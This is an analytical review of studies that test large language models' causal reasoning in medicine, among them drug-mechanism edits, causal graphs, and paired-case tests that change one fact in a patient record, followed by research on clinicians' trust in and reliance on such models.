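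The questions mostly test recall, with a little application. One set is about a 61-year-old woman who smokes and has an HbA1c of 8.2, which is in the diabetic range. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. The intervention question asks how her HbA1c will have changed seven months after she quits smoking. The counterfactual question asks whether it would still be 8.2 if she had never smoked. A model can answer both by recalling that smoking impairs the body's response to insulin, and o1 gave essentially that reason both times.

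This may explain why the scores did not fall at each level of the ladder. Of the 66 answers at each level, most raters accepted 45 on association, 60 on intervention and 54 on counterfactuals.

The study's abstract reports specificity of 0.93 for o1 and 0.80 for Llama, but its results table reports 0.70 and 0.62. The abstract's figures are identical to the table's sensitivity on counterfactual questions, so someone may have copied the wrong column. The table's specificity figures are also imprecise, because specificity depends on the answers counted as wrong and there were few of them. For example, a majority of raters rejected only three of the 66 counterfactual answers.

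The study also reports an agreement of 0.04 on the 24 counterfactual questions with the answer "altered outcome". This may be how often the two models gave the same answer, since 0.04 is about one question in 24. On the HbA1c question, o1 answered "altered outcome" and Llama answered "decrease". Both meant that the woman's HbA1c would have been lower, but a comparison of labels would count the answers as different. The figure probably doesn't mean that the raters disagreed almost completely, because their average agreement was 0.91 on the counterfactual answers that most of them accepted.

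Both models predicted that her HbA1c would decrease after she quit smoking. Both outputs cited improved insulin sensitivity as a reason, and Llama's also cited reduced inflammation. But in a cohort of people with diabetes, Lycett and colleagues (2015) found that HbA1c rose temporarily after quitting. If the rise lasts into the seventh month, the answer "decreased" is wrong.

The cohort is observational, so it does not settle the question. Some people quit because their health is getting worse, and that decline could itself raise HbA1c. The cohort still shows why a plausible mechanism is not enough to predict the direction of an effect. Quitting can improve insulin sensitivity but can also change the body in ways that raise blood sugar, and the result at seven months depends on the size and timing of these changes.

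Expert ratings are a poor safeguard against this kind of error. A rater who knows the mechanism the model cites will tend to find the answer convincing, and raters are not required to check what happened to people who quit. The ratings therefore measure how well an answer agrees with medical opinion. Trial results or a carefully adjusted cohort would make a better answer key for questions about intervention.

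### Drug mechanisms with one link changed

Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) test recall and application separately in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* They start from DrugMechDB, a database of how drugs act in 4,664 drug–disease pairs. Each description is a graph that runs from the drug, through proteins and bodily processes, to the disease.

To test recall, they asked GPT-4o for the mechanism in 1,000 of these pairs, mixed with 1,000 pairs that should have none. In half of the latter, the drug is contraindicated for the disease. GPT-4o returned a mechanism, right or wrong, for 85% of the real pairs and correctly returned none for 98% of the others. About 37% of the intermediate steps matched the database, and 90% of the links that could be compared ran in a consistent direction. The match on steps is low partly because medical texts describe the same mechanism in different levels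 of detail. GPT-4o did no worse when the prompt described the disease without naming it, so it was not relying on the name alone.

To test application, the researchers changed one link in a mechanism and asked what would follow. ACE inhibitors can illustrate this. These drugs block ACE, an enzyme that produces angiotensin II, which raises blood pressure. If the drug did not affect ACE in some patients, it would be useless to them, at least by this mechanism. If it made ACE more active instead, it could raise their blood pressure further. A harder version changes a link further along, such as the one between ACE and angiotensin II, without mentioning how that link relates to the drug, so the model has to infer the connection.

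Other questions add a link between two mechanisms. With one such link, for example, acamprosate, a drug for alcohol dependence, would also treat high blood pressure. In the control questions, the change makes no difference or the new link runs in the wrong direction to help. A model that reacts to any reported abnormality gets these wrong.

OpenAI's o4-mini and the small open model Qwen3-4B did best and were nearly tied, followed by o3, o3-mini and GPT-4o. The models did better when the prompt supplied the original mechanism than when they had to recall it, so some of their mistakes came from failures of recall. They also did much worse on changes deep in the chain than on changes to a link that starts at the drug.

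Because the researchers invented the changes, the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Correct answers here are therefore better evidence that a model can apply causal knowledge than those to the laboratory questions. But the answer key assumes that the database lists every way a drug works. A model that accounts for a second, unlisted mechanism and answers that the drug is only partly blocked is marked wrong, even though it may be right about the patient.

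### Knowing a rule and using it

A model can identify a rule of causal inference as correct and still fail to apply it. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tested for this with statements about clinical trials. The model must classify each statement as following from a premise, contradicting it, or neither. In a causal attribution item, the premise might report that some patients improved after taking a drug, with no comparison group, and the statement might be that the drug was effective. A separate probe tests knowledge of the rule by asking the model to judge the claim that such a result does not prove effectiveness because there is no comparison group.

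Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 91.8% on the probes and 25% on the main items. These averages cover four kinds of item: causal attribution; combinations of drug, dose and diagnosis; claims made on authority; and risks the text does not state. The researchers report that, on causal attribution, models tended to treat a large observed improvement as proof that the drug worked. The models usually gave the same answer when asked again, so their mistakes were systematic.

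The gap is partly real, but the test exaggerates it because the probes are easier than the main items. A probe has two possible answers instead of three, and it states the reason, so the model only has to recognise it. A more serious problem is that the answer key for causal attribution is "contradiction", which the researchers define as a premise and a statement that cannot both be true. A drug can be effective even if a trial had no comparison group, so by this definition the premise leaves open whether the drug works. A cautious model that gave this answer would have been marked wrong, just like one that took the improvement as proof. The test also has only ten items of each kind.

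If the gap remains with a corrected answer key, it affects how physicians should word their questions. "Did the drug work in this trial?" resembles the main items, while "Does this trial show that the drug worked?" is closer to the probes. A model might answer the second question correctly after getting the first one wrong.

### Estimating effects from data

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a test in which models must draw causal conclusions from data. It has 75 questions and 75 datasets, each with more than 500 simulated records. The researchers wrote the equations that produced the data, so they know the true effects and have a more reliable answer key than expert opinion.

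The questions cover 15 traps, including the reversal when treated patients are sicker than untreated ones. Each question comes in five versions. The easiest names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it. The hardest, which is closest to what a physician would type, asks only whether the treatment causally affects the outcome. GPT-4o graded the answers against a hidden scoring guide, and three statisticians graded 150 of them as a check.

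The researchers tested ten models in two ways. In one, the model read the raw data and answered directly. In the other, it wrote a program to analyse the data and then interpreted the results. Writing code improved scores in all six question categories and narrowed the differences between models. Without code, models had the most trouble with questions about effects that pass through an intermediate variable and about whether a result carries over to a different population.

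Part of the improvement probably comes from better arithmetic. A model that reads hundreds of records without a calculator may choose the right groups to compare and still miscalculate the rates. Code removes this difficulty, but the model still has to choose what to adjust for. The direct scores therefore understate models' knowledge of causal inference, and a product that can run code should do better than the same model without it.

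A further experiment shows that models may ignore the data when they don't calculate. The researchers gave three models data on a drink's health effects and changed only the drink's name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged "HealthPlus" beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. Each model was right in two cases out of four, as one would expect if it ignored the data. The drink's name should not affect the answer, whereas *MedEinst* (2026) alters one item of a patient's history that should change the diagnosis.

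The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be less influenced by the label. But the effect is a danger in medicine, because a drug's name leads a model to draw on what it has read about the drug. This is useful for recall but can override the patient records the model has been given.

### Joining a language model to causal tools

Since models do better when a program does the calculation, one can divide the work so that the language model supplies background knowledge and other tools supply the statistics. For the hospital with a thousand infected patients, the process would go like this:

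1. The language model proposes the relevant variables and a causal graph. It might suggest severity, treatment and death, with arrows from severity to the other two and from treatment to death.
2. A clinician checks the graph. She looks for missing variables, such as frailty, and asks whether staff recorded severity before treatment began.
3. A statistical program uses the graph to decide what to adjust for and estimates the effect. Here it adjusts for severity and finds that treatment lowers mortality from 22% to 15%.
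4. The language model reports the estimate and its assumptions in plain language.

Models already make mistakes in the first step. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the treatment, the outcome, the variables that precede treatment, and the mediators (the variables through which the treatment acts). The tasks were not medical. On everyday "what if" questions, GPT-5 scored 92.3 out of 100 for treatments and 87.4 for mediators. On questions about what a piece of code would do, it scored 69.3 and 63.2. If a model mistakes a mediator for a confounder, the statistical program will adjust for it and remove part of the effect it is supposed to measure.

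*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) combined language models with causal discovery algorithms, which infer a causal graph from patterns in data. The algorithms were used to find the likely causes of seven hospital outcomes, such as death, sepsis and readmission within 30 days. The language models then predicted the outcomes from those causes alone. The data came from MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III.

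Restricting the input to likely causes improved the predictions only slightly. Wang and colleagues blame the algorithms' strict assumptions, which real clinical data often violate. The 15 language models also did worse than ordinary statistical models that used all the available information. For death in hospital in MIMIC-III, the best language model had an AUC of 0.87 and the best statistical model 0.91. For readmission, the best language model had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance, and the best statistical model 0.73. The statistical models had the advantage of training on thousands of patients from the same databases, while the language models in this comparison had received no examples.

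Predictive accuracy is also the wrong measure of causal knowledge. Removing a misleading association, like the one between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records, can make a model's predictions worse but make it safer for guiding treatment. The small gain in REACT-LLM therefore does not show that the causal information was useless. Wang and colleagues found language models more promising for editing the lists of causes that the algorithms produced.

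### Graphs that language models propose

*LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine?* (Mathur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared graphs from six language models with graphs drawn by clinical experts. One set of graphs covered 13 variables related to pregnancy complications, with data on 3,856 first-time mothers. The other covered eight variables related to brain injury in children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, with data on 71 children.

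When the researchers asked about one pair of variables at a time, some models contradicted themselves by saying that A causes B and also that B causes A. To remove such loops from the ECMO graph, the researchers had to delete 20 of the 46 arrows that Llama proposed. The models did better when they saw all the variables and drew the whole graph at once:

| Source of graph | ECMO: arrows to correct | ECMO: wrong effects | Pregnancy: arrows to correct | Pregnancy: wrong effects |
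|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 | 5 | 17 | 44 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 0 | 21 | 50 |
| Gemini | 9 | 10 | 16 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 15 | 20 | 53 |
| Llama | 14 | 12 | 26 | 53 |
| OpenBioLLM (medically tuned) | 9 | 19 | 32 | 54 |
| Best algorithm using data alone | 8.0 | 14.9 | 31.8 | 80.6 |

"Arrows to correct" is the number of arrows that must be added, deleted or reversed to get the experts' graph. "Wrong effects" is the number of pairs of variables for which the graph leads to a wrong conclusion about how changing one would affect the other. With 13 variables there are 156 pairs, counting each direction separately, so even the best pregnancy graph was wrong about nearly a quarter of them, too many for a physician to rely on it. Still, most of the models' graphs were closer to the experts' than the algorithms' graphs were, which supports the researchers' view that language models are useful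 for a first draft. The experts' graphs are also incomplete, so some arrows counted as false may be real.

The researchers then tried to improve the drafts by deleting arrows that the order of events made impossible or the data did not support. This removed false arrows from nearly all the ECMO graphs. In the pregnancy study, it left most of the graphs drawn in one go about as good as before or slightly worse. Mathur and colleagues suggest that for a rare condition, models guess at links between things that are not associated, and data can expose these. There is far more writing about pregnancy, good and bad, and the false links that models pick up from it tend to join things that do vary together.

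For example, in the experts' graph, polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal disorder, affects body mass index (BMI), which in turn affects the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Gemini's corrected graph has no arrow from PCOS to BMI, but has one directly from PCOS to preeclampsia. PCOS and preeclampsia are associated whether the effect is direct or passes through BMI, so the data support the false arrow. The procedure also cannot add the missing arrow, because it only deletes arrows.

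### Errors that the estimate does not reveal

Some mistakes in a graph don't affect the estimate. DeepSeek's ECMO graph had six false arrows but led to no wrong conclusions about effects, because it contained all of the experts' arrows. An extra arrow only allows for a possible effect, which the program can estimate as zero given enough data.

A missing arrow is more dangerous because it rules out an influence before anyone looks at the data. Suppose PCOS raises BMI and also raises blood pressure in some other way. PCOS then confounds the relationship between BMI and blood pressure. A program working from a graph without the arrow from PCOS to BMI would not adjust for PCOS and would overstate how much losing weight lowers blood pressure.

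A reversed arrow can be just as harmful. With an arrow from severity to treatment, the program adjusts for severity and estimates that treatment lowers mortality among the thousand patients. With the arrow reversed, it does not adjust and estimates that treatment raises mortality. Checking the fit cannot reveal the mistake because all three variables are linked, so either graph can reproduce every number in the table. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

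The program will run without an error message in either case, and the language model can write a clear, medically sensible account of either result. The clinician has to catch the mistake in the second step, when she checks the graph. She can do this only if she sees the graph itself, including which arrows the model left out, and knows or can find out when the staff recorded severity.

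## Tests that change one fact in the patient record

A physician who gives a language model a patient's record usually gets back a recommendation without a causal graph she can check. But researchers can find out which facts the recommendation depends on by changing one fact in the record and asking again.

### How a paired-case test works

A paired-case test has four steps:

1. The researcher picks a case and a fact in it that should decide the answer, such as a lab result that determines which drug will work.
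2. She writes down how the answer should change if that fact were different.
3. She changes the fact, leaves the rest of the record alone and gives the model both versions.
4. She compares the two answers with what she wrote down.

The second step has to come before the model runs. Long answers nearly always differ a little between runs, so someone who looks for a meaningful difference afterwards will usually find one.

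The reverse test changes a fact that should not affect the model's answer. Researchers need both tests. A model that recommends the same drug to everyone with pancreatic cancer would pass the reverse test perfectly, while a model that changes its advice after any edit would often pass the test that changes a decisive fact.

In causal terms, the edit is an intervention on the model's input, not on the patient. The researcher sets one entry in the record to a new value, much as the do-operator sets a treatment. Unlike a physician, who sees only the outcome of the treatment given, she can observe the model's answers to both the original and the edited record. If they differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the model's answer depends on the edited fact.

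A prediction that changes when one fact changes doesn't show that the model can predict what a treatment would do. Deleting asthma from a record would make the pneumonia model predict a higher risk of death, which is the wrong direction for deciding whom to send home. A physician's answer key would expose this mistake, but it wouldn't detect a model that has only learned that texts mentioning a certain lab result also tend to mention a certain drug, because that association gives the right answer for both versions of the record. Paired cases mainly test application, rather than recall or derivation.

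### Cancer records and the Causal Sensitivity Score

In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) used this method on 224 cases from tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. The records have a median length of about 80,000 characters. Software applied up to 12 kinds of edit to them, and each of six models summarised the record and then recommended treatments. A language model compared the recommendations before and after each edit, giving 1 point for the expected change, 0.5 for a partial change and 0 for none. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average of these points.

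One kind of edit concerns HER2, a protein that some breast and stomach tumours produce in large amounts. Drugs such as trastuzumab target it. In breast and stomach cancer cases, the software changes "HER2-positive" in the record to "HER2-negative". The model should then drop trastuzumab, pertuzumab, tucatinib and T-DXd (trastuzumab with a chemotherapy drug attached). It scores 1 if it drops every HER2 drug, 0.5 if it drops some of them or only includes doubts in its rationale, and 0 if it leaves them unchanged.

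Even this simple item has a debatable answer key. T-DXd also works against some breast cancers with low levels of HER2, which laboratories have traditionally reported as HER2-negative. A model that still recommended T-DXd for such a patient might be right but would lose at least half a point.

| Edit | Cases | Grok 4.20 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
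| Biomarker reversed (such as HER2) | 129 | 0.496 | 0.477 | 0.523 | 0.504 | 0.415 | 0.326 |
| Failed treatment added | 269 | 0.868 | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.582 |
| Biomarker deleted | 80 | 0.225 | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.406 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
| Surgery added or removed | 306 | 0.172 | 0.142 | 0.119 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| All, including 5 changes of cancer stage | 789 | 0.473 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.427 | 0.394 | 0.309 |

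Most models usually changed their advice when the record showed that a treatment had already failed. They rarely did so when an operation was added to the record or removed from it, and even the best model scored only 17.2% on these edits. Surgery accounts for 306 of the 789 edits, so it lowers every model's total score. Without it, the totals would range from about 48% to 66%.

Turk calls the surgery result a universal safety blind spot, which would be serious because drugs given after a tumour has been removed serve a different purpose from drugs given while it is still there. But the edits may explain much of the failure. Three medical professionals reviewed 100 of the edited cases and flagged 37 as medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 surgery cases. In some, the software had added curative surgery to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread. It could also delete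 an operation from one part of a record while other notes still described the patient as "post-op". A careful physician might suspect a clerical error in either case and keep the original plan, but a model that did so scored 0.

Turk replies that the scores remain low without the incoherent cases. Excluding them leaves 20 surgery cases, one to five per model, which is too few to tell how large the problem is.

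The right response to an implausible record isn't always obvious. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes a related test that replaces the treatment named in real trial evidence with an invented word, another medical term, something non-medical or a toxic substance. If the edit makes a poison appear effective, a model cannot both follow the evidence and answer safely. The researcher must decide before scoring whether the faithful answer or the safe one counts as correct.

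Turk also measured how well each model's recommendations for the unedited cases matched those of a panel of oncologists. GPT-5 ranked first on agreement with the panel and fourth on causal sensitivity, while Grok 4.20 ranked last on agreement and first on causal sensitivity. The evidence is weak for Turk's description of the two rankings as nearly opposite. Their rank correlation is −0.49, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. With only six models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance 36% of the time.

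The scores also depend on which model judges. GPT-5.4 judged the other five models, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged GPT-5.4. When Opus judged all six, the ranking stayed the same, but GPT-5.4's gap to the next model shrank from 8.5 points to 2.7. The automatic judge matched the majority of the human annotators on 69 of 100 cases. The judge's and annotators' average scores were closer (0.10 and 0.09 for surgery), so the averages are more trustworthy than the scores on single cases.

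Turk, the sole author, works at Protege, a data company, and wrote the edits and scoring rules without independent clinical review. Turk fixed the rules before testing any model, so they weren't chosen to suit the results, but they could still contain medical mistakes. Every edit is meant to change the advice, so the study doesn't test whether models keep their advice the same when the changed fact shouldn't affect it.

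In a second experiment, the models had to use a software tool to fetch the record one section at a time. On 100 surgery edits, five of the six models improved, by 2.5 points (GPT-5.4 mini) to 20.3 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6). GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050, although it looked up much the same sections as the others. Turk suggests that GPT-5.4 has trouble using the information rather than finding it.

Most of the improvement was in partial credit. GPT-5's fully correct answers rose from 2% to 8%, and its partly correct answers rose from 9% to 31%. When the edit removes an operation, a model earns partial credit if its rationale mentions the change but its recommendations stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 14% fully correct. The experiment also changed the prompts and divided the record into short sections, so the improvement may not come from the tool itself.

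### Diagnoses that should flip

*MedEinst* tests diagnosis with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. It is named after the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution stops someone from seeing a better one.

In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. He and a relative have both had a collapsed lung before, and the expected diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The edited version replaces his earlier collapsed lung with a past deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the expected diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism. The family history stays in the record as a distraction, and in the researchers' example, the model still diagnosed a collapsed lung.

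The cases come from DDXPlus, a collection of computer-generated patients. The researchers selected cases whose true diagnosis and strongest competitor differed in probability by less than 0.5%. A language model then replaced the findings that favored the true diagnosis with findings that favored the competitor.

The main measure is the trap rate, which is the share of correctly diagnosed original cases for which the model gave the same diagnosis after the edit. The table shows the trap rate for nine of the 15 language models and for an agent the researchers built. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

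| Model | Original case correct | Kept old diagnosis (trap rate) | Gave new diagnosis | Gave another disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Kimi K2 | 48% | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| MedGemma 27B (medically tuned) | 41% | 54% | 29% | 18% |
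| Baichuan-M2 32B (medically tuned) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Lingshu 32B (medically tuned) | 28% | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| ECR-Agent (built on Qwen3-32B) | 69% | 34% | 35% | 31% |

The last two columns cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that stronger models are more easily trapped because they have learned the usual patterns too well. GPT-5 has a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both gave the correct new diagnosis 29% of the time. Claude's trap rate is lower because it named a third disease more often, which is no better for the patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Baichuan-M2 fit the researchers' explanation better, since they usually kept the old diagnosis and rarely gave the new one.

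GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped to screen the test's pairs. The test included a pair only if at least two of three models (these two and DeepSeek-R1) agreed that the edited case pointed to the new diagnosis, so at least one of GPT-5 and Gemini must have accepted each pair. Judging a proposed diagnosis seems to be easier for these models than producing it, much as the models in the clinical-trial test could recognise a rule that they failed to apply.

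Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% valid. But no physicians took the test, so we don't know what their trap rate would be, and it might not be low. A young man with sudden chest pain and a family history of collapsed lungs could have a collapsed lung whether or not he once had a clot. A physician would order imaging to check for both conditions, but the test requires a single diagnosis without imaging.

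### What the causal-graph agent adds

The researchers' own system, ECR-Agent, makes Qwen3-32B work through a fixed procedure. It lists up to five possible diagnoses and separately records which findings are present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical databases for evidence that would distinguish the diagnoses and links everything in a graph. For each disease, it asks what one would expect to see if the patient had it, and adds a penalty for each expected finding that is missing. The score for disease *d* is

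S(d) = w_m N_match − w_c N_conflict − w_s N_missing,

where each N counts links of one type and each w is a weight. The model makes the final diagnosis using these scores, its first impression and similar past cases.

The agent got both cases right in 24.2% of pairs, about twice as often as Qwen3-32B alone (11.9%). But most of the gain came from diagnosing more of the original cases correctly. When the original diagnosis was correct, the share of edited cases also diagnosed correctly rose only from 29% to 35%. The agent had also learned from 853 training cases from the same source, with feedback from GPT-5, while the other models received no examples.

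The researchers match the agent's steps to the three levels of Pearl's ladder, but the match is loose. Searching for more evidence doesn't change anything about the patient, and asking which findings a disease usually produces is prediction. The agent's reasoning about the 22-year-old is also unsound. It reached the expected diagnosis of embolism partly by treating his past clot as a reason to rule out a collapsed lung, although people who have had clots can also have collapsed lungs. It also marked down the diagnosis of a collapsed lung because the record contained no scan that showed one. The procedure doesn't prevent such mistakes, but it makes them easy to find by recording each link.

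### Vital signs, sex and ethnicity

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) made 166,731 smaller edits to 1,001 intensive-care admission notes from MIMIC-IV. Each edit changed one vital sign or the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Eight models predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care. If an edit moved a vital sign further from normal, the predicted risk of death and length of stay should both rise.

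With the full notes, the predicted risk of death moved in the expected direction for an average of 67.1% of the vital-sign edits, compared with about 50% by chance. With short notes that contained only vital signs and demographic details, the average was 87.9%. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of the vital signs. Because that information also shows how ill the patient is, the predicted risk could reasonably change less, but it should still move in the expected direction.

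But some of the responses counted as wrong may be sensible. The researchers changed the two blood pressure numbers separately, so an edit could put the lower number above the upper one, which is impossible. Their scale also rates high and low values as equally bad. It counts an upper blood pressure of 130 as worse than 110, although doctors in intensive care usually worry more about pressure that is too low.

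The study also shows that high accuracy can be misleading. On the short notes, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B predicted death or survival with 93% accuracy, the highest of the eight models. But only 7% of the patients died, so a program that always predicted survival would be equally accurate. Edits to vital signs changed this model's prediction only 1.6% of the time.

Changing the patient's sex or ethnicity is a reverse test. The average effects were small, but these edits changed the predicted category in up to 23% of cases. Where differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for White, Asian and Pacific patients.

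It is less clear that the models should have ignored these facts. If Black patients at this hospital did stay longer, perhaps because they received worse care, using ethnicity could make the prediction more accurate. But this pattern, like the asthma one, would be a bad basis for treatment decisions, so a reverse test has to specify which decision the answer will inform.

### Changing the statement or the answer options

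Other tests keep the patient's record the same and change what the model is asked about it. *MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) gives a model parts of a real discharge summary from MIMIC-IV and asks it to classify a statement by whether it is true in general and whether the record supports it. Software writes the statements by swapping or recombining terms from medical databases. In one example, the statement names a genuine treatment for acid reflux, but this patient's reflux was treated with omeprazole, a different class of drug.

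Two errors are especially dangerous. A model may treat a true statement as supported by the record when it isn't, which Qu and Färber call hallucinated support. A physician could then think that a patient is taking a drug she never received. A model may also accept a false statement because all its terms appear in the record, which they call truth inversion. For example, it might link one of the patient's drugs to the wrong disease in her record.

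They report that current models often make both errors. Further training on pairs of good and bad statements, with a heavier penalty for the dangerous confusions, raised the model's overall score (macro-F1) by 16.4 points and eliminated truth inversion. This is promising, but software built the training and test statements in the same way. As with CLadder, some of the gain may therefore come from learning how the test is written.

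Bedi and colleagues changed the answer options instead. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA exam questions with "None of the other answers" (The Decoder, *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*). A clinical expert confirmed that this was the only right answer in 68 of the questions. A model that works out the answer should choose the new option, while one that matches familiar patterns may choose a wrong one.

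The researchers tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, according to PcMed Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports 6 errors on the 68 questions for DeepSeek, 18 for ChatGPT and 26 for Meta's Llama. These figures may instead be the drop in correct answers from the original questions, but the differences between models are large either way.

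Models may fail this test for more than one reason. Exam questions often ask for the best available option, and a second-best treatment can look acceptable once the best one is removed. Models may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is rarely correct. A physician who asks an open question gives the model no options, so this weakness may matter less in practice than the failure to account for a changed fact.

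### Why models do better on mARC

Within a year, models went from scoring well below physicians to about the same level on mARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue suggests a wrong answer. The set comes from Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*. In one question, a lethargic patient is taking warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely. This would normally raise the suspicion of a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain because of a made-up condition called "Nobrain syndrome". The right answer is to obtain more history, and GPT-4o instead chose to reverse the warfarin.

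Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, express this structure in logic as

K ∪ {B} ⊢ ¬H.

K is general medical knowledge, including the fact that a brain bleed requires a brain. B is the blocking fact (no brain), H is the hypothesis the cue suggests (a bleed), and ⊢ means "implies". Anyone who combines K and B must reject H.

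In the 2025 study, five physicians averaged 66%, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50% and o1 scored 48%. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians'. The physicians' average is uncertain because there were only five of them (95% confidence interval 55% to 75%).

Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. The five best models answered 55% to 70% of these correctly and consistently over 15 runs, while the physicians averaged 36%. Choosing questions that physicians did badly on favors the models, so a fair comparison would also include the questions that models most often missed.

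Newer models partly explain the improvement on mARC, but they can't fully explain why mARC results look so much better than those of MedEinst, since Gemini 2.5 Pro matched physicians on mARC but had a trap rate of 61% on MedEinst. The amount of reasoning may have differed, because Shidara and colleagues set every reasoning model to its highest effort, whereas MedEinst only asked for step-by-step reasoning.

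The tests also require different kinds of inference. A missing brain rules out a brain bleed in one step of logic, but a past clot only makes an embolism more likely, so the model has to weigh it against the rest of the case. The mARC questions are short and obviously strange, which may make a model more likely to treat them as trick questions. In Turk's cancer cases, the decisive fact can be one line in 80,000 characters, with nothing to mark it as important.

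The answer format probably also helps models on mARC. Each question includes the right answer among its options, and 53 of the 100 include an option to seek more information. In MedEinst the model has to produce the diagnosis itself, and in Turk's study it has to produce a full set of recommendations. Newer models may also do better on mARC because they learned from its questions, which Kim and colleagues put online in early 2025. MedEinst and Turk's study don't report physicians' scores, so models might be close to human level there too.

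mARC doesn't use paired cases. In every question the familiar answer is wrong, so a model could score well by always avoiding it. Shidara and colleagues did vary each patient's age by up to ten days between runs, a small reverse test, but they did not remove the blocking facts. If the patient on warfarin had a brain, a CT scan to look for bleeding would be sensible. Asking the same model both versions would show whether it responds to the missing brain or just avoids the familiar answer.

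## How clinicians' trust and reliance are measured

A model's wrong answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Paired-case tests measure how often models make errors, but finding out whether clinicians notice them requires other methods. Trust questionnaires and records of clinicians' actions often give different results.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as prescribing the drug a model suggested.

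Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See therefore advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

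Calibrated trust does not guarantee calibrated reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A physician may know that a model is right 80% of the time without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Varying her trust by task helps. Given the results of Rao and colleagues, for example, she should trust a model more on the final diagnosis than on the differential.

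Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice against the available evidence or one's own better judgement. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, distinguishes it from miscalibrated trust, a gap between a clinician's confidence in a system and the system's reliability. A physician who knows a model's error rate can still accept a wrong answer on a busy night because checking takes effort.

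### Why trust scores and behaviour diverge

In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust influences the intention to rely on it. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on it. For example, a physician may trust a tool but have no time to open it, while a junior doctor may doubt a model's advice about a rare disease but follow it because she trusts her own knowledge even less. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues conclude in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

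Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that the average correlation between people's trust in it and their dependence on it was quite low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire scores for reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its advice, which means the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in that tendency.

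Even a perfect correlation between trust and reliance would not show whether people followed the right advice. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a model that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who follows it in seven. If she rejects the three wrong answers, all her decisions are correct. If she accepts the three wrong answers and rejects three right ones, only four of her decisions are correct. Her trust score and her rate of following advice could be the same in both cases.

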